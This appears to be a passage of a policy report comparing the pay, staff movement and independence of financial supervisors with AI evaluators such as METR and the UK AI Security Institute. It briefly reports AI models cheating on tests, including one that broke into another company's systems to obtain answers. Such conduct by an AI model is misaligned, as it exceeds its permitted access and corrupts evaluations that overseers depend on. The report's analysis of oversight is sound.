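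For the German banks, missing expertise is a more plausible explanation, although better examiners would still have struggled because supervisors reviewed each model separately. A model might predict a default rate of 0.38 percent for 1,000 loans, or about four defaults a year, when the true rate is 0.54 percent, or about five. Chance often changes the count by two, so an examiner could not prove that the model was wrong. Across 100 such portfolios, the models would predict 380 defaults and the banks would have about 540, a gap far too large for chance unless a recession had caused many companies to fail together.

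Behn and colleagues detected the bias by pooling data from 45 banks over five years. Supervisors could have done the same without paying salaries close to those at the banks, but they would have had to wait several years for enough defaults, and they could not see the interest rates on individual loans.

Behn and colleagues say their evidence is consistent with supervisors being either naive or captured by the banks. Large banks gained most from the new approach, and those that adopted it increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to the others. But they could have gained by hiring good consultants, without influencing supervisors. Alternatively, officials may have known about the low estimates and tolerated them to encourage banks to adopt the system. The economists reject this explanation because regulators later described the problem as unwelcome. That is weak evidence, since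 officials would be unlikely to admit they had planned it.

They also doubt that more supervisors, or models written by supervisors, would solve the problem, because of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have something to gain from it. Banks would learn which loans' risks the official model underestimated and make more of those loans. The warning is fair, but a supervisor's model would at least stop each bank from choosing the method that suits it. The study gives some support for limiting banks' choices. Where banks could estimate the size of their losses as well as the chance of default, risk weights were lower and actual losses higher, although the differences were mostly not statistically significant.

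### Limits on models and supervisors' own stress tests

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on minimum values for banks' default estimates and tighter rules for producing them. It also introduced an "output floor". Once the floor is fully in force, the total risk-weighted assets of a bank that uses its own models cannot fall below 72.5 percent of what the standard approach would give. If the standard approach gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €50 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion.

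Supervisors need little modelling skill to apply this floor, and a bank at the floor gains nothing by lowering its risk estimates. But the floor partly restores a flaw that Basel II was meant to correct, because a bank at the floor can no longer reduce its capital requirement by lending to safer companies with the same standard risk weight.

The European Union is phasing in the floor, which began at 50 percent in January 2025, stands at 55 percent in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5 percent in 2030, with some exceptions that last longer. Britain set January 2027 as its start date. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 already stopped large banks from using models to go below the general minimum. US regulators proposed in 2023 to end the use of internal models for credit risk, but they did not adopt that version after banks strongly opposed it.

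Supervisors have also checked the remaining models more thoroughly. In 2017 the European Central Bank began a review with around 100 staff and more than 200 on-site examinations. By its end in 2021, the review had raised the banks' risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, which means €22 billion more capital at a requirement of 8 percent. Thorough checks can evidently correct a lot if a supervisor has enough staff to do them.

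In a supervisory stress test, the regulator measures a bank's risk itself. US regulators tested the 19 largest banking groups in early 2009 and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. The Federal Reserve now tests large banks regularly. It designs a hypothetical severe recession, collects detailed data on each bank's loans and uses its own models to estimate the losses. If a bank's capital ratio would fall from 12 to 9 percent in that recession, the bank must normally keep an extra 3 percentage points above the minimum, plus an allowance for dividends.

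The Federal Reserve still needs accurate loan data from the banks and people who can build good models. But one team can apply the same models to every bank instead of checking hundreds of different ones, and it can compare the results directly. However, the test's usefulness for every bank then depends on whether the supervisor anticipated the right danger. The main scenario for the 2022 stress test assumed that short-term interest rates would stay near zero. Rising rates helped bring down Silicon Valley Bank the following year, though the bank was not yet subject to the test.

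Banks have long complained that they cannot predict their capital requirements without seeing the Federal Reserve's models. In October 2025 the Fed proposed publishing the models and inviting comments on them and on each year's scenarios. Outsiders could then find mistakes that Fed staff had missed, but banks could also see which risky assets the models treat as safe and buy more of them.

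## Oversight bodies that pay close to industry rates

In 2002 Congress let the SEC match other regulators' pay but not Wall Street's, so the agency's later record is weak evidence about what closing the gap would do. A few oversight bodies pay much closer to industry rates. The two American ones are the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the accounting firms that audit listed companies, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers. Two others, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) and the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), act as central banks and supervise banks. Their governments consider private-sector pay when setting public pay.

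### Legal form, funding and pay

PCAOB (2025) describes the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board as a nonprofit corporation that Congress established, so it is outside the federal pay scale. Its money comes mainly from an annual fee on listed companies and brokers, not from the accounting firms it inspects. The SEC appoints and removes its five members and approves its budget.

Until 2026, the chair of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) earned $672,676 and the other members $546,891. These salaries had not changed since 2009 and were high partly to attract people from the private sector, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026). In 2009 the chair of the SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, earned $162,000 according to eFinancialCareers, about a quarter of the PCAOB chair's salary.

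FINRA, which some people have proposed as a model for an AI watchdog, is a private nonprofit that oversees about 3,200 firms under the SEC's supervision. Those firms pay most of its costs and hold some of its board seats, though only board members from outside the industry sit on its pay committee. According to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026), FINRA compares its salaries mainly with those at financial firms, because it recruits from them and loses staff to them, but it concedes that it cannot match the stock some of them offer. Its chief executive has a salary of $1.1 million and received an incentive payment of $2.51 million in 2026. The next-highest-paid executive received about $1.6 million in total.

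High pay at FINRA extends beyond executives. In 2024 it spent $1,098 million on compensation and benefits, or roughly $260,000 for each of the about 4,200 employees it had at the end of the year. That includes pensions, health insurance and probably some severance pay, so the average salary was lower. All employees can earn a bonus, but FINRA does not take fines into account when it sets pay. Markopolos, by contrast, wanted the SEC to put a tenth of its fines into bonuses.

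FINRA reports that in 2025 its staff carried out 970 routine examinations of firms and barred 187 people from the industry. These totals don't show whether FINRA's staff find more misconduct than lower-paid examiners would.

### How KPMG obtained the inspection lists

The PCAOB inspects an accounting firm by choosing some of its audits and checking the records behind them, known as work papers. If the firm learns early which audits the board has chosen, it can tidy up those files before inspectors see them.

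KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, had done badly in earlier inspections and was eager for better results. In 2015 it hired Brian Sweet, who brought confidential information from the PCAOB, and Cynthia Holder, who had led inspections there. Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB, then passed on confidential lists of the KPMG audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Prosecutors said he did so because he hoped to get a job at KPMG, according to Going Concern's *Turns Out the Secret PCAOB Inspection List Isn’t Intangible Property*.

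Senior people at KPMG used the lists to have work papers reviewed and revised after the firm had issued its audit reports, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). KPMG's inspection results improved substantially, according to the summary of the SEC's order in FindKnowDo's *Accounting Firm Settles SEC Charges of Using Stolen Data*. The scheme ended in 2017, after someone at KPMG reported it.

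The legal case took another seven years:

- In January 2018 the SEC charged six accountants, including former PCAOB staff and former KPMG partners.
- In March 2019 a jury convicted Wada and David Middendorf, who had been in charge of audit quality at KPMG, of wire fraud and of conspiring to commit it. It acquitted both of conspiring to defraud the United States, according to Investment Executive. The others pleaded guilty.
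- In June 2019 KPMG admitted the facts in the SEC's order and paid a $50 million penalty. The penalty also covered cheating by its auditors on training exams, some of which an earlier SEC order had required them to take.
- In April 2022 the PCAOB fined KPMG's former head of audit $100,000 for failing to supervise the people involved.
- In December 2023 an appeals court sent the case against Middendorf and Wada back to the trial court so that prosecutors could drop it.
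- In March 2024 a judge threw out Holder's conviction, the last one left. She had already served eight months in prison, according to Bloomberg Law's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024).

The convictions were overturned because wire fraud requires taking someone's property. In 2022 the same appeals court had ruled in another case that advance information about a regulator's plans was not government property. According to the law firm King & Spalding, prosecutors then conceded that their evidence did not show the PCAOB's information was property either. No court found that the leaks had not happened, and KPMG's settlement stayed in place.

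### Why high pay did not prevent the leak

The best-known PCAOB salaries were those of the five board members, none of whom leaked the lists. For an inspector, a job at KPMG could still mean better pay and higher status. Sweet and Holder had already left the PCAOB, so its salaries no longer gave them a reason to be careful.

Matching industry pay would not have been much of a deterrent, because an inspector who earns the industry rate can lose the job and find another at the same pay.

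Suppose that leaking a list is worth $100,000 to an inspector, in the form of a better job, and the chance of detection is one in four. Becker and Stigler's formula implies that dismissal would have to cost the inspector three times as much, or $300,000, to deter the leak. If the inspector expected to stay another ten years, the PCAOB would have to pay about $30,000 a year more than any other employer, ignoring interest. The formula leaves out the risk of prison, which should deter many people at any salary. Pay parity mainly helps to recruit and keep staff, and does much less to keep them honest.

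Without raising salaries, the PCAOB could have made a leak harder or less useful by telling fewer employees which audits it had chosen to inspect, or by choosing them later.

The leak shows that an overseer with unusually well-paid leaders can still have the problem that the quid pro quo view predicts. The information was secret, and the firm that most wanted it was also a likely next employer. But one leak does not show that high pay is useless against misconduct, since nobody can count the leaks that better-paid staff decided against.

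### What the PCAOB's inspection results show

The deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits in which PCAOB staff find serious faults, is the closest thing to a measure of the board's effect. The rate had risen for two years in a row when the board set its 2024 budget, then fell in the preliminary results for 2024 and 2025. Board members' pay stayed the same throughout, so it cannot explain the rise or the fall.

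PCAOB board member Christina Ho says in her *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget* that the board's budget grew by about 40 percent between 2022 and 2025. More inspectors may have pushed auditors to improve, but the deficiency rate would also fall if inspectors became less thorough. A firm can also improve its inspection results by cheating, as KPMG did.

Ho argued that if a rising deficiency rate had justified hiring more staff, a falling one should justify cutting them. By that reasoning, an overseer would lose staff whenever its work succeeded. Her enforcement figures are harder for the PCAOB to defend. From January 2022 to March 2025, about 27 percent of its enforcement orders were for minor breaches such as failing to file reports, and these orders brought in only 6 percent of the penalties. The organisation evidently spent time on easy cases despite high pay at the top.

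### Hong Kong and Singapore

In Hong Kong, the government's Financial Secretary sets the HKMA's pay each year after seeing consultants' surveys of the financial sector. Variable pay, which depends on performance, was about 20 percent of total pay in the 2026 review (HKMA, 2026). *Corporate Functions*, a chapter of the HKMA's annual report, gives the pay of the most senior staff. The table compares it with pay at Hang Seng Bank (The Standard, *Hang Seng Bank CEO's pay rises 9pc to $21.6m*) and at the city's stock exchange (Caixin Global, *Hong Kong Exchange CEO Earns HK$38 Million as Profits Hit Record*, 2026).

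| Post | Total pay (HK$ million) |
|---|---|
| Stock exchange, chief executive, 2025 | 37.8 |
| Hang Seng Bank, chief executive, 2023 | 21.7 |
| HKMA, chief executive, 2025 | 10.5 |
| HKMA, deputy chief executives, 2025 average | 9.3 |
| Hang Seng Bank, chief financial officer, 2023 | 6.6 |
| HKMA, executive directors, 2025 average | 5.9 |

The HKMA's chief executive earned about US$1.3 million, roughly half as much as the head of Hang Seng Bank. One level down, the HKMA's deputies earned more than the bank's chief financial officer, and the HKMA's executive directors earned nearly as much. Two companies are a small sample, but the pattern fits the earlier finding that the gap is widest at the top.

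The HKMA's vacancies suggest that the pay gap also depends on the job. At the start of 2026, 15 of the 120 posts below department head in its investment office were empty, compared with 9 of 204 in banking supervision. Investment managers can usually earn far more elsewhere than bank supervisors can, though some of the empty investment posts might have been new.

Turnover in the HKMA's banking departments was stable at 4.5 percent over five years, according to Chon's 2019 review of Hong Kong's bank supervision for the International Monetary Fund (IMF). That is low, but attrition among FDIC examiners was only 6 percent in 2023, even though the gap between their pay and Wall Street's is much wider than the HKMA's gap with industry. In the HKMA's banking supervision department, which had 187 people, the difference is about three departures a year.

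Chon called the HKMA's workforce highly competent but thought its supervisors were stretched. Nine of them handled the ratings and day-to-day supervision of 85 smaller banks. The team responsible for 17 local banks, including three of the most important, had shrunk from 26 people to 18 in three years, partly because the HKMA had moved staff into specialist teams. The HKMA was also relying more on outside auditors, whose reviews more than doubled between 2017 and 2018. The strain may partly reflect the trade-off between pay and staff numbers in Bond and Glode's model. The HKMA had been adding supervisors, but the banks' assets had grown by 31 percent in five years.

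There is less evidence on Singapore. At Davos in 2009 Tony Tan, then a senior executive of the government's investment fund, said of public servants' pay, "We lock remuneration to the market". eFinancialCareers quotes The New York Times as reporting that some senior regulators earned seven-figure salaries. The policy is clearest for ministers, whose benchmark salary is the median income of the 1,000 highest-earning Singaporeans, less 40 percent "to reflect the ethos of political service", according to the Public Service Division's *Building a strong team for Singapore*. The formula does not apply to staff of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, so it is better evidence of the government's attitude to public pay than of what a bank examiner earns.

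The IMF's *Singapore* (2013) rated the country's financial regulation and supervision among the best in the world, and the IMF also praised the HKMA's experienced staff. It is tempting to credit their pay, but several other explanations are at least as good:

- Both authorities are powerful central banks as well as supervisors, and that status may attract people whom a stand-alone regulator could not.
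- Both work in small cities with few comparable employers. This might make a job at the regulator harder to replace, or it might make staff keener to please the few banks that could hire them.
- Hong Kong shares the hardest work. All 29 of the world's most important banks operated there in 2018, but none had its headquarters there, so foreign supervisors were responsible for each group as a whole.
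- The IMF compares a country's rules and practices with international standards. It does not measure how many losses the supervisors prevented.

Even if pay did help, two well-run financial centres could not show how much. A better test would follow one authority through a large change in pay and compare it with similar authorities whose pay did not change, as Chen and colleagues did for performance pay in the United States.

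### Political limits on high pay

An oversight body that pays industry salaries needs politicians to keep accepting those salaries, and in the United States many stopped in 2025. On May 22 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a tax and spending bill that would have abolished the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and given its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to TXCPA's *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (2025). On June 19 the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its procedures, ruled that the provision would need 60 votes instead of a simple majority, which effectively blocked the provision.

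Senate Republicans also wanted to cut the pay of Federal Reserve staff who don't work on monetary policy, presumably including bank supervisors, to match Treasury pay. They expected this to save $1.4 billion. The parliamentarian blocked that plan too, according to Accounting Today's *Cuts to PCAOB and more blocked from tax bill*.

The SEC could cut the PCAOB's pay without Congress. The SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins, forced out the PCAOB's chair in July 2025 and signalled that salaries would probably fall. The board offered a 20 percent cut in October, but on December 19 it voted to cut the chair's pay by 52 percent and the other members' by 42 percent. The SEC approved the budget on January 22, 2026. The chair's new salary is about $323,000 and the other members' about $317,000, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*. Both are close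 to the OCC's cap of $319,800, so the board went from roughly industry pay to a senior bank regulator's pay.

The cuts to board pay save about $1.3 million a year, only 3 percent of the reduction in the PCAOB's budget. Atkins voted against the board's budget in 2007 because of the salaries, and in a 2026 statement published by Mondo Visione he said the cut brought them closer to "the ethos of public service". He objected to high pay in principle, so evidence that it improved inspections might not have changed his mind. Companies and brokers, not taxpayers, fund the PCAOB, but this did not protect it from the cuts.

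By early February the SEC had replaced four of the board's five members, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* (2026), so some people will evidently do the job for half the old salary. But a board seat brings much more influence and public standing than an inspector's job. The 2026 budget also cut money for recruitment and relocation, reduced the planned headcount from 864 to 817, and paid for consultants to review the PCAOB's pay strategy, so inspectors' salaries could be cut next.

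Hong Kong has kept its policy of market pay, but with limits. In 2015 the HKMA chief executive's fixed pay could rise no faster than inflation and his variable pay was capped, according to the South China Morning Post. A senior legislator had earlier argued that the HKMA should consider civil servants' raises before deciding its own. The HKMA froze fixed pay in April 2025, and that year the pay of the stock exchange's chief executive rose 39 percent. Even an authority that follows market pay can fall behind it in a good year for finance, which is when Bond and Glode expect regulators to leave.

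FINRA's executives have fared better, although the SEC oversees their pay too. The chief executive's incentive payment was higher in 2026 than in 2024. The firms FINRA regulates seem willing to fund it, but they also benefit when it spends less. In 2025 its board approved $150 million in rebates to member firms, and its headcount fell from about 4,200 to 3,700 after a voluntary buyout and a reorganisation.

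## Pay and staff movement at AI safety institutes and evaluators

As in finance, the best-paid overseers of AI companies work outside government. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, advertises research salaries that start well above the highest salary offered by the US government's AI testing centre, yet says it cannot find enough people to hire.

### Advertised salaries

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the civil service, but it roughly doubles the base salaries of its technical staff with a "technical allowance". Its advert for a *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, which closed in June 2026, lists a pay scale from £65,000 to £145,000. The institute expected to hire at level 4, which pays £85,000 to £95,000, including a base salary of £44,195.

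The AI Security Institute contributes 28.97 percent of base salary to an employee's pension and nothing on the allowance. At level 4 the contribution is about £12,800, or 14 percent of the £90,000 total pay. The institute's advert *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, which closed in July, kept total pay the same but moved about £3,000 at each level from the allowance into base salary, which adds about £900 a year to the pension contribution. Base salary is the same at the top two levels, so promotion to level 7 raises only the allowance.

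The US equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), since renamed CAISSI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In December 2025, NIST advertised a job for an AI research scientist at $120,579 to $195,200, with the top of the range just below the 2026 cap on General Schedule pay. In another advert, CAISI was hiring under a special authority for occupations in which NIST has "a severe shortage of candidates". That job comes with performance pay and may include a one-year trial period.

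METR pays much more. *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), a March advert from METR, offered $285,548 to $503,116 in Berkeley, California. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* gave a base range of $250,000 to $450,000 for someone to lead researchers and said METR was open to paying exceptional candidates much more. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a critical blog post, reports that in September METR was offering a computer forensics specialist $402,048 to $578,583.

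The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* compares pay at AI companies with the cap on most federal salaries, which is just under $200,000. Researchers who join the companies straight from a PhD often receive twice the cap in total pay, or roughly $390,000, and senior researchers often receive at least five times the cap, or roughly $980,000. The federation, a policy research group, was arguing for a national laboratory that could compete for the same people. Its figures cover AI researchers in general, not only those who work on safety.

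| Employer | Post | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Research engineer or scientist, level 4 | £85,000 to £95,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Level 7, the top of the scale | £145,000 |
| CAISI | AI research scientist | $120,579 to $195,200 |
| METR | Technical staff, March 2026 | $285,548 to $503,116 |
| METR | Computer forensics, September 2026 | $402,048 to $578,583 |
| AI companies | New PhD, total pay | Often about $390,000 |
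| AI companies | Senior researcher, total pay | About $980,000 or more |

The pay gap opens much earlier in a career in AI than in finance. For bank regulators, the gap is large mainly at senior ranks or when the alternative is a trading job. A new PhD who chooses CAISI over an AI developer may earn half of the developer's offer or less in the first year.

Government institutes also compete for staff with other overseers, such as the nonprofit METR. The midpoint of CAISI's salary range is about $158,000, which is 40 percent of METR's March midpoint of about $394,000. METR's lowest March salary is 2.4 times the midpoint of the UK institute's level 4 pay range, assuming an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound. The comparability rule discourages banking regulators from outbidding each other, but it does not stop a nonprofit from outbidding a government institute for AI researchers.

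### More money than people

In August 2026 METR's founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that the main limit on AI safety research was a shortage of people. She said METR could already raise the funds it needed. METR had 35 staff and wanted to be many times larger, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider's report. Neev Parikh, a researcher at METR, said the shortage limited how many questions the team could study and wanted the field to be ten times bigger.

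This is puzzling if low pay keeps people out of oversight, because METR pays high salaries and has money to hire. Part of the explanation may be that a developer's full offer can still be much larger. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Business Insider that its salaries are close to the companies' but come without shares.

METR may also be selective. METR's *Careers* describes a hiring process that can include a coding test, a take-home test, several interviews and a trial of about two days in the office. An employer that rejects most applicants will be short of staff even when many people want the job. METR could lower its standards, as Bond and Glode's agency would, but that would help only if several less skilled people could do the work of one expert. If nobody on the team can tell whether a model is cheating on a test, adding more people without that skill won't help much.

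The third explanation is that there are too few experts. The whole field can have a shortage even if any one evaluator could hire enough people by raising pay. Suppose, for illustration, that developers employ 1,000 people who could do METR's work. METR would need only 35 of them, or 3.5 percent, to double in size, and could probably get them by paying enough. But if ten evaluators and institutes each wanted 70 more people, they would need 700. Unless most of the developers' experts left, higher pay would then mostly move the same experts from one overseer to another.

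The UK AI Security Institute pays far less than METR, but according to its *About* page it has more than 100 technical staff, about three times METR's entire workforce. This suggests that salaries aren't the only influence on recruitment. London salaries are probably lower in general, and some recruits may value being close to the government. The institute also has £66 million a year. If 100 technical staff earned an average of £110,000, their salaries would total £11 million, or a sixth of the budget. Doubling their pay would cost another £11 million before pensions and payroll taxes, which is a lot for a public body but not obviously impossible. Civil service pay rules and politics may limit salaries more than the budget does.

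The shortage will matter more if governments require outside audits. Irwin (2026) reported in Transformer's *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that too few people had the skills for the strongest proposals, and that training more could take longer than many realise. The law professor Kevin Frazier told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one", and that few people can answer both technical and corporate governance questions. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs audit standards, called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask" but not insurmountable.

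In October, six METR staff received access to Anthropic similar to an employee's. That is 17 percent of the 35 staff METR had in August, so giving six developers the same attention would take its entire staff. After Illinois passed an audit requirement in July, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), a column in CPA Practice Advisor, complained that the state had described a profession that does not exist.

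A legal requirement could also make recruitment easier. Painter thought more developer staff might join METR if there were a clear system of regulation, even without higher pay. People may be reluctant to leave a developer for an evaluator whose findings the developer can ignore. The OTS examiners at Washington Mutual had a similar problem with their own managers, even though they had legal authority.

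### Moves between developers and overseers

Many people who evaluate AI models learned how at the companies that build them. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 to start METR, and had also worked with the chief scientist of DeepMind, Google's AI company, according to METR's *Beth Barnes*. Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer, previously led OpenAI's governance team. The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, came instead from GCHQ, the British intelligence agency.

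More researchers left developers in 2026. Joe Benton resigned from Anthropic's safety team in late August and announced a move to METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton argued that competition pushes every frontier developer to spend too little on safety. Benton also wrote that an AI company could lose control of its systems without the public finding out, and that a working example of independent checks might change the companies' incentives. The essay doesn't mention pay. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for independent safety research around the same time, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026).

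Moves like these fit Bond and Glode's assumption that some people value oversight work for reasons other than salary. Benton, Barnes and Leung learned at the developers before they became overseers, which reverses the career path in the regulatory schooling view. The oversight bodies gained staff whom the industry had already trained, but those staff also brought ties to old colleagues and habits of thought from the companies they now evaluate.

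In the United States, politics can block a move from an AI company to a government institute. The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct CAISI, then replaced Burns during onboarding with Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, first reported the change in The Daily Signal in April. Anthropic was in a dispute with the government at the time because it had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the defence secretary had called the company a supply chain risk. A Commerce official said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. If the reason was Burns's work at Anthropic, an institute may lose candidates it could have afforded.

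Named examples of staff leaving an institute for a developer are much harder to find. The closest is Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in 2026, though that is not a job at the company. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) calls him a seasoned AI safety and technology official. More people may make this move than the lack of examples suggests, because researchers who quit a developer over safety tend to announce it and attract reporters, while a civil servant who accepts a better-paid job has little reason to publicize it.

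This evidence covers only a handful of careers, and there seems to be no AI equivalent of Lucca and colleagues' study of bank regulators' careers. One would be difficult to do now because METR and the UK institute's technical teams together have only around 135 people. If 8 percent left each year, about the rate estimated earlier for bank regulators, there would be about 11 departures a year to study. With so few, it would take a long time to learn whether lenient evaluators got better jobs.

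### The dispute over evaluators' ties

Critics, including some White House officials and AI executives, say that evaluators are too close to the companies, Curi reported in Axios in September 2026. An investigation of OpenAI prompted the criticism. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get the answers to a test it was taking. OpenAI invited two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined only after the investigation ended.

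METR's main defence is that, according to 金融界, it takes no money from frontier developers or their employees. It does accept computing power from the developers, and it acknowledges that they have provided model access and "tokens", the units in which they charge for using a model. Ottenheimer reports that METR's investigation used about $400,000 of credits donated by OpenAI, which also had the right to redact the report. That is about one METR researcher's annual pay. The credits are less worrying than cash because METR can't pay salaries with them, but without the donation it would have had to buy credits or do less work.

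The other defence, which AI companies and safety officials gave to Axios, is that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to judging what models can do. In finance, supervision has gone wrong both when examiners knew too little about the business, as the SEC's did with Madoff, and when the supervisor knew the firm well but deferred to it, as the OTS did with Washington Mutual.

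The broadest criticism comes from the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he maps the connections among members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR. He argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. Rajiv Dattani, for instance, is a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, and he advised another member, Transluce, when it was starting up. Page Hedley, who runs a third member, Guidelight, has worked for OpenAI and for a charitable funder. Much of the money comes from donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. Bak-Coleman compares this to environmental inspectors being funded by charities tied to oil companies.

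The comparison is a fair challenge to a rule that covers only direct payments. A donor who owns shares in a developer can lose money when an evaluator reports something alarming, whether the donor funds the evaluator directly or through a charity. But the map shows only connections, which don't prove that any findings were biased and could bias an evaluator in either direction. A company's friends might want a gentle report, while a donor who fears a catastrophe might prefer a frightening one. METR has published findings unfavorable to a developer. In June it found that an unreleased OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeatedly cheated on difficult tests, and it gave OpenAI the findings before the model's release. As with the SEC's enforcement cases, though, outsiders can see only the findings that an evaluator chose to pursue.

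Bak-Coleman also holds evaluators to METR's own conflict-of-interest policy. The policy tells staff to list every potential conflict on a project and then ask whether a reasonable outsider reading the list would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The test is demanding because it covers friendships and marriages as well as money. Its weakness is that METR has to guess what the outsider would think, and people in a close-knit field may find their own connections ordinary.

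### What AEF-1 asks about employment

METR helped develop AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independence. Under the standard, the company under evaluation must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose relevant conflicts of interest. Evaluators also state on a checklist whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the company or one of its direct competitors.

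Someone who left the company last month can therefore answer no. So can someone who is about to join it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, calls this a glaring loophole and gives three examples:

- **Job talks.** One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic while working on an assessment of the company before its stock market listing. The answer to the question about simultaneous employment was still "No".
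- **Recent employment.** Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and is credited in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which evaluated OpenAI. The AEF-1 checklist in that report does not mention the earlier job.
- **Past consulting.** Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk that AI could manipulate people's opinions, and contributed to the company's safety document for its model GPT-4o. Hewitt later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model.

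None of this shows that anyone softened a finding. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosures, so METR told readers about the conflict even though the checklist had no question about it. AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts might cover all three cases. But without specific questions, disclosure depends on evaluators recognising a conflict themselves.

Research on finance supports the complaint about job talks more strongly than Bak-Coleman does. The rating analysts in Cornaggia and colleagues' study favoured their future employers just before they moved, the period AEF-1 leaves out. For recent employment, the closest evidence is Kubic and Toynbee's study of SEC reviewers and their former accounting firms. In both cases the person's employer at the time was the overseer, so asking about simultaneous employment would have revealed nothing.

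The temptation also depends on where the evaluator works. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who is offered a job at four times their current salary in the middle of an evaluation. METR's staff are unlikely to get such an offer, because METR already pays close to the companies' rates. A researcher on £90,000 at the UK institute could more easily get one. High pay removes some of the temptation, but an evaluator, like the PCAOB inspector who leaked to KPMG, may want the new job for its status or for the work itself.

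Another gap in AEF-1 is that it does not expressly forbid one developer from controlling another developer's evaluator. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire. Anthropic invested in the company in April 2025, and OpenAI chose it as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake, if Anthropic still has it, but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman accepts that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

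Developers also have leverage over evaluators that is unrelated to careers, because evaluators need their permission to test unreleased models. A developer that dislikes one report can refuse access for the next. Bak-Coleman says AEF-1 offers no solution to this. A bank cannot refuse access to an examiner, who has a legal right to see its books.

METR could close the employment loophole without losing any evaluators if they only had to disclose past jobs, but barring them from evaluations would restrict its staffing much more. Bak-Coleman points to the journal *PNAS*, which asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. If METR instead excluded anyone who had worked for the company being evaluated or a direct competitor in that period, Benton could not evaluate any frontier developer until August 2030, because Anthropic competes with all of them. A ban limited to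 the former employer would leave Benton free to evaluate OpenAI and Google. A rule for job talks could be narrower still, with an evaluator excluded from one company's assessment only while the two were negotiating. Even a team of 35 could probably manage that.

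## AI oversight proposals modelled on financial supervision

Several plans for overseeing AI companies copy institutions from finance. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and cited as precedent the supervisors who work alongside bank employees. Other plans propose bodies like the private firms that audit company accounts, or like FINRA. Backers of these plans have mostly discussed access and legal powers, and less often what evaluators earn or where they may work afterwards.

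### Evaluators who work inside the companies

Anthropic chose METR for the role. In October it gave six METR employees workspace, equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto the findings, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Such a rule removes an evaluator's current financial interest but does not address the influence of a hoped-for future job.

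Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that Anthropic could withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

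The objection that METR lacks authority is hard to answer, because Anthropic could end METR's access and need not act on its findings, whereas a bank regulator can insist on both access and corrections. But METR can publish its findings, which gives it an advantage over a bank examiner. The managers who failed to act on their examiners' private warnings about Washington Mutual would have found a public report harder to ignore.

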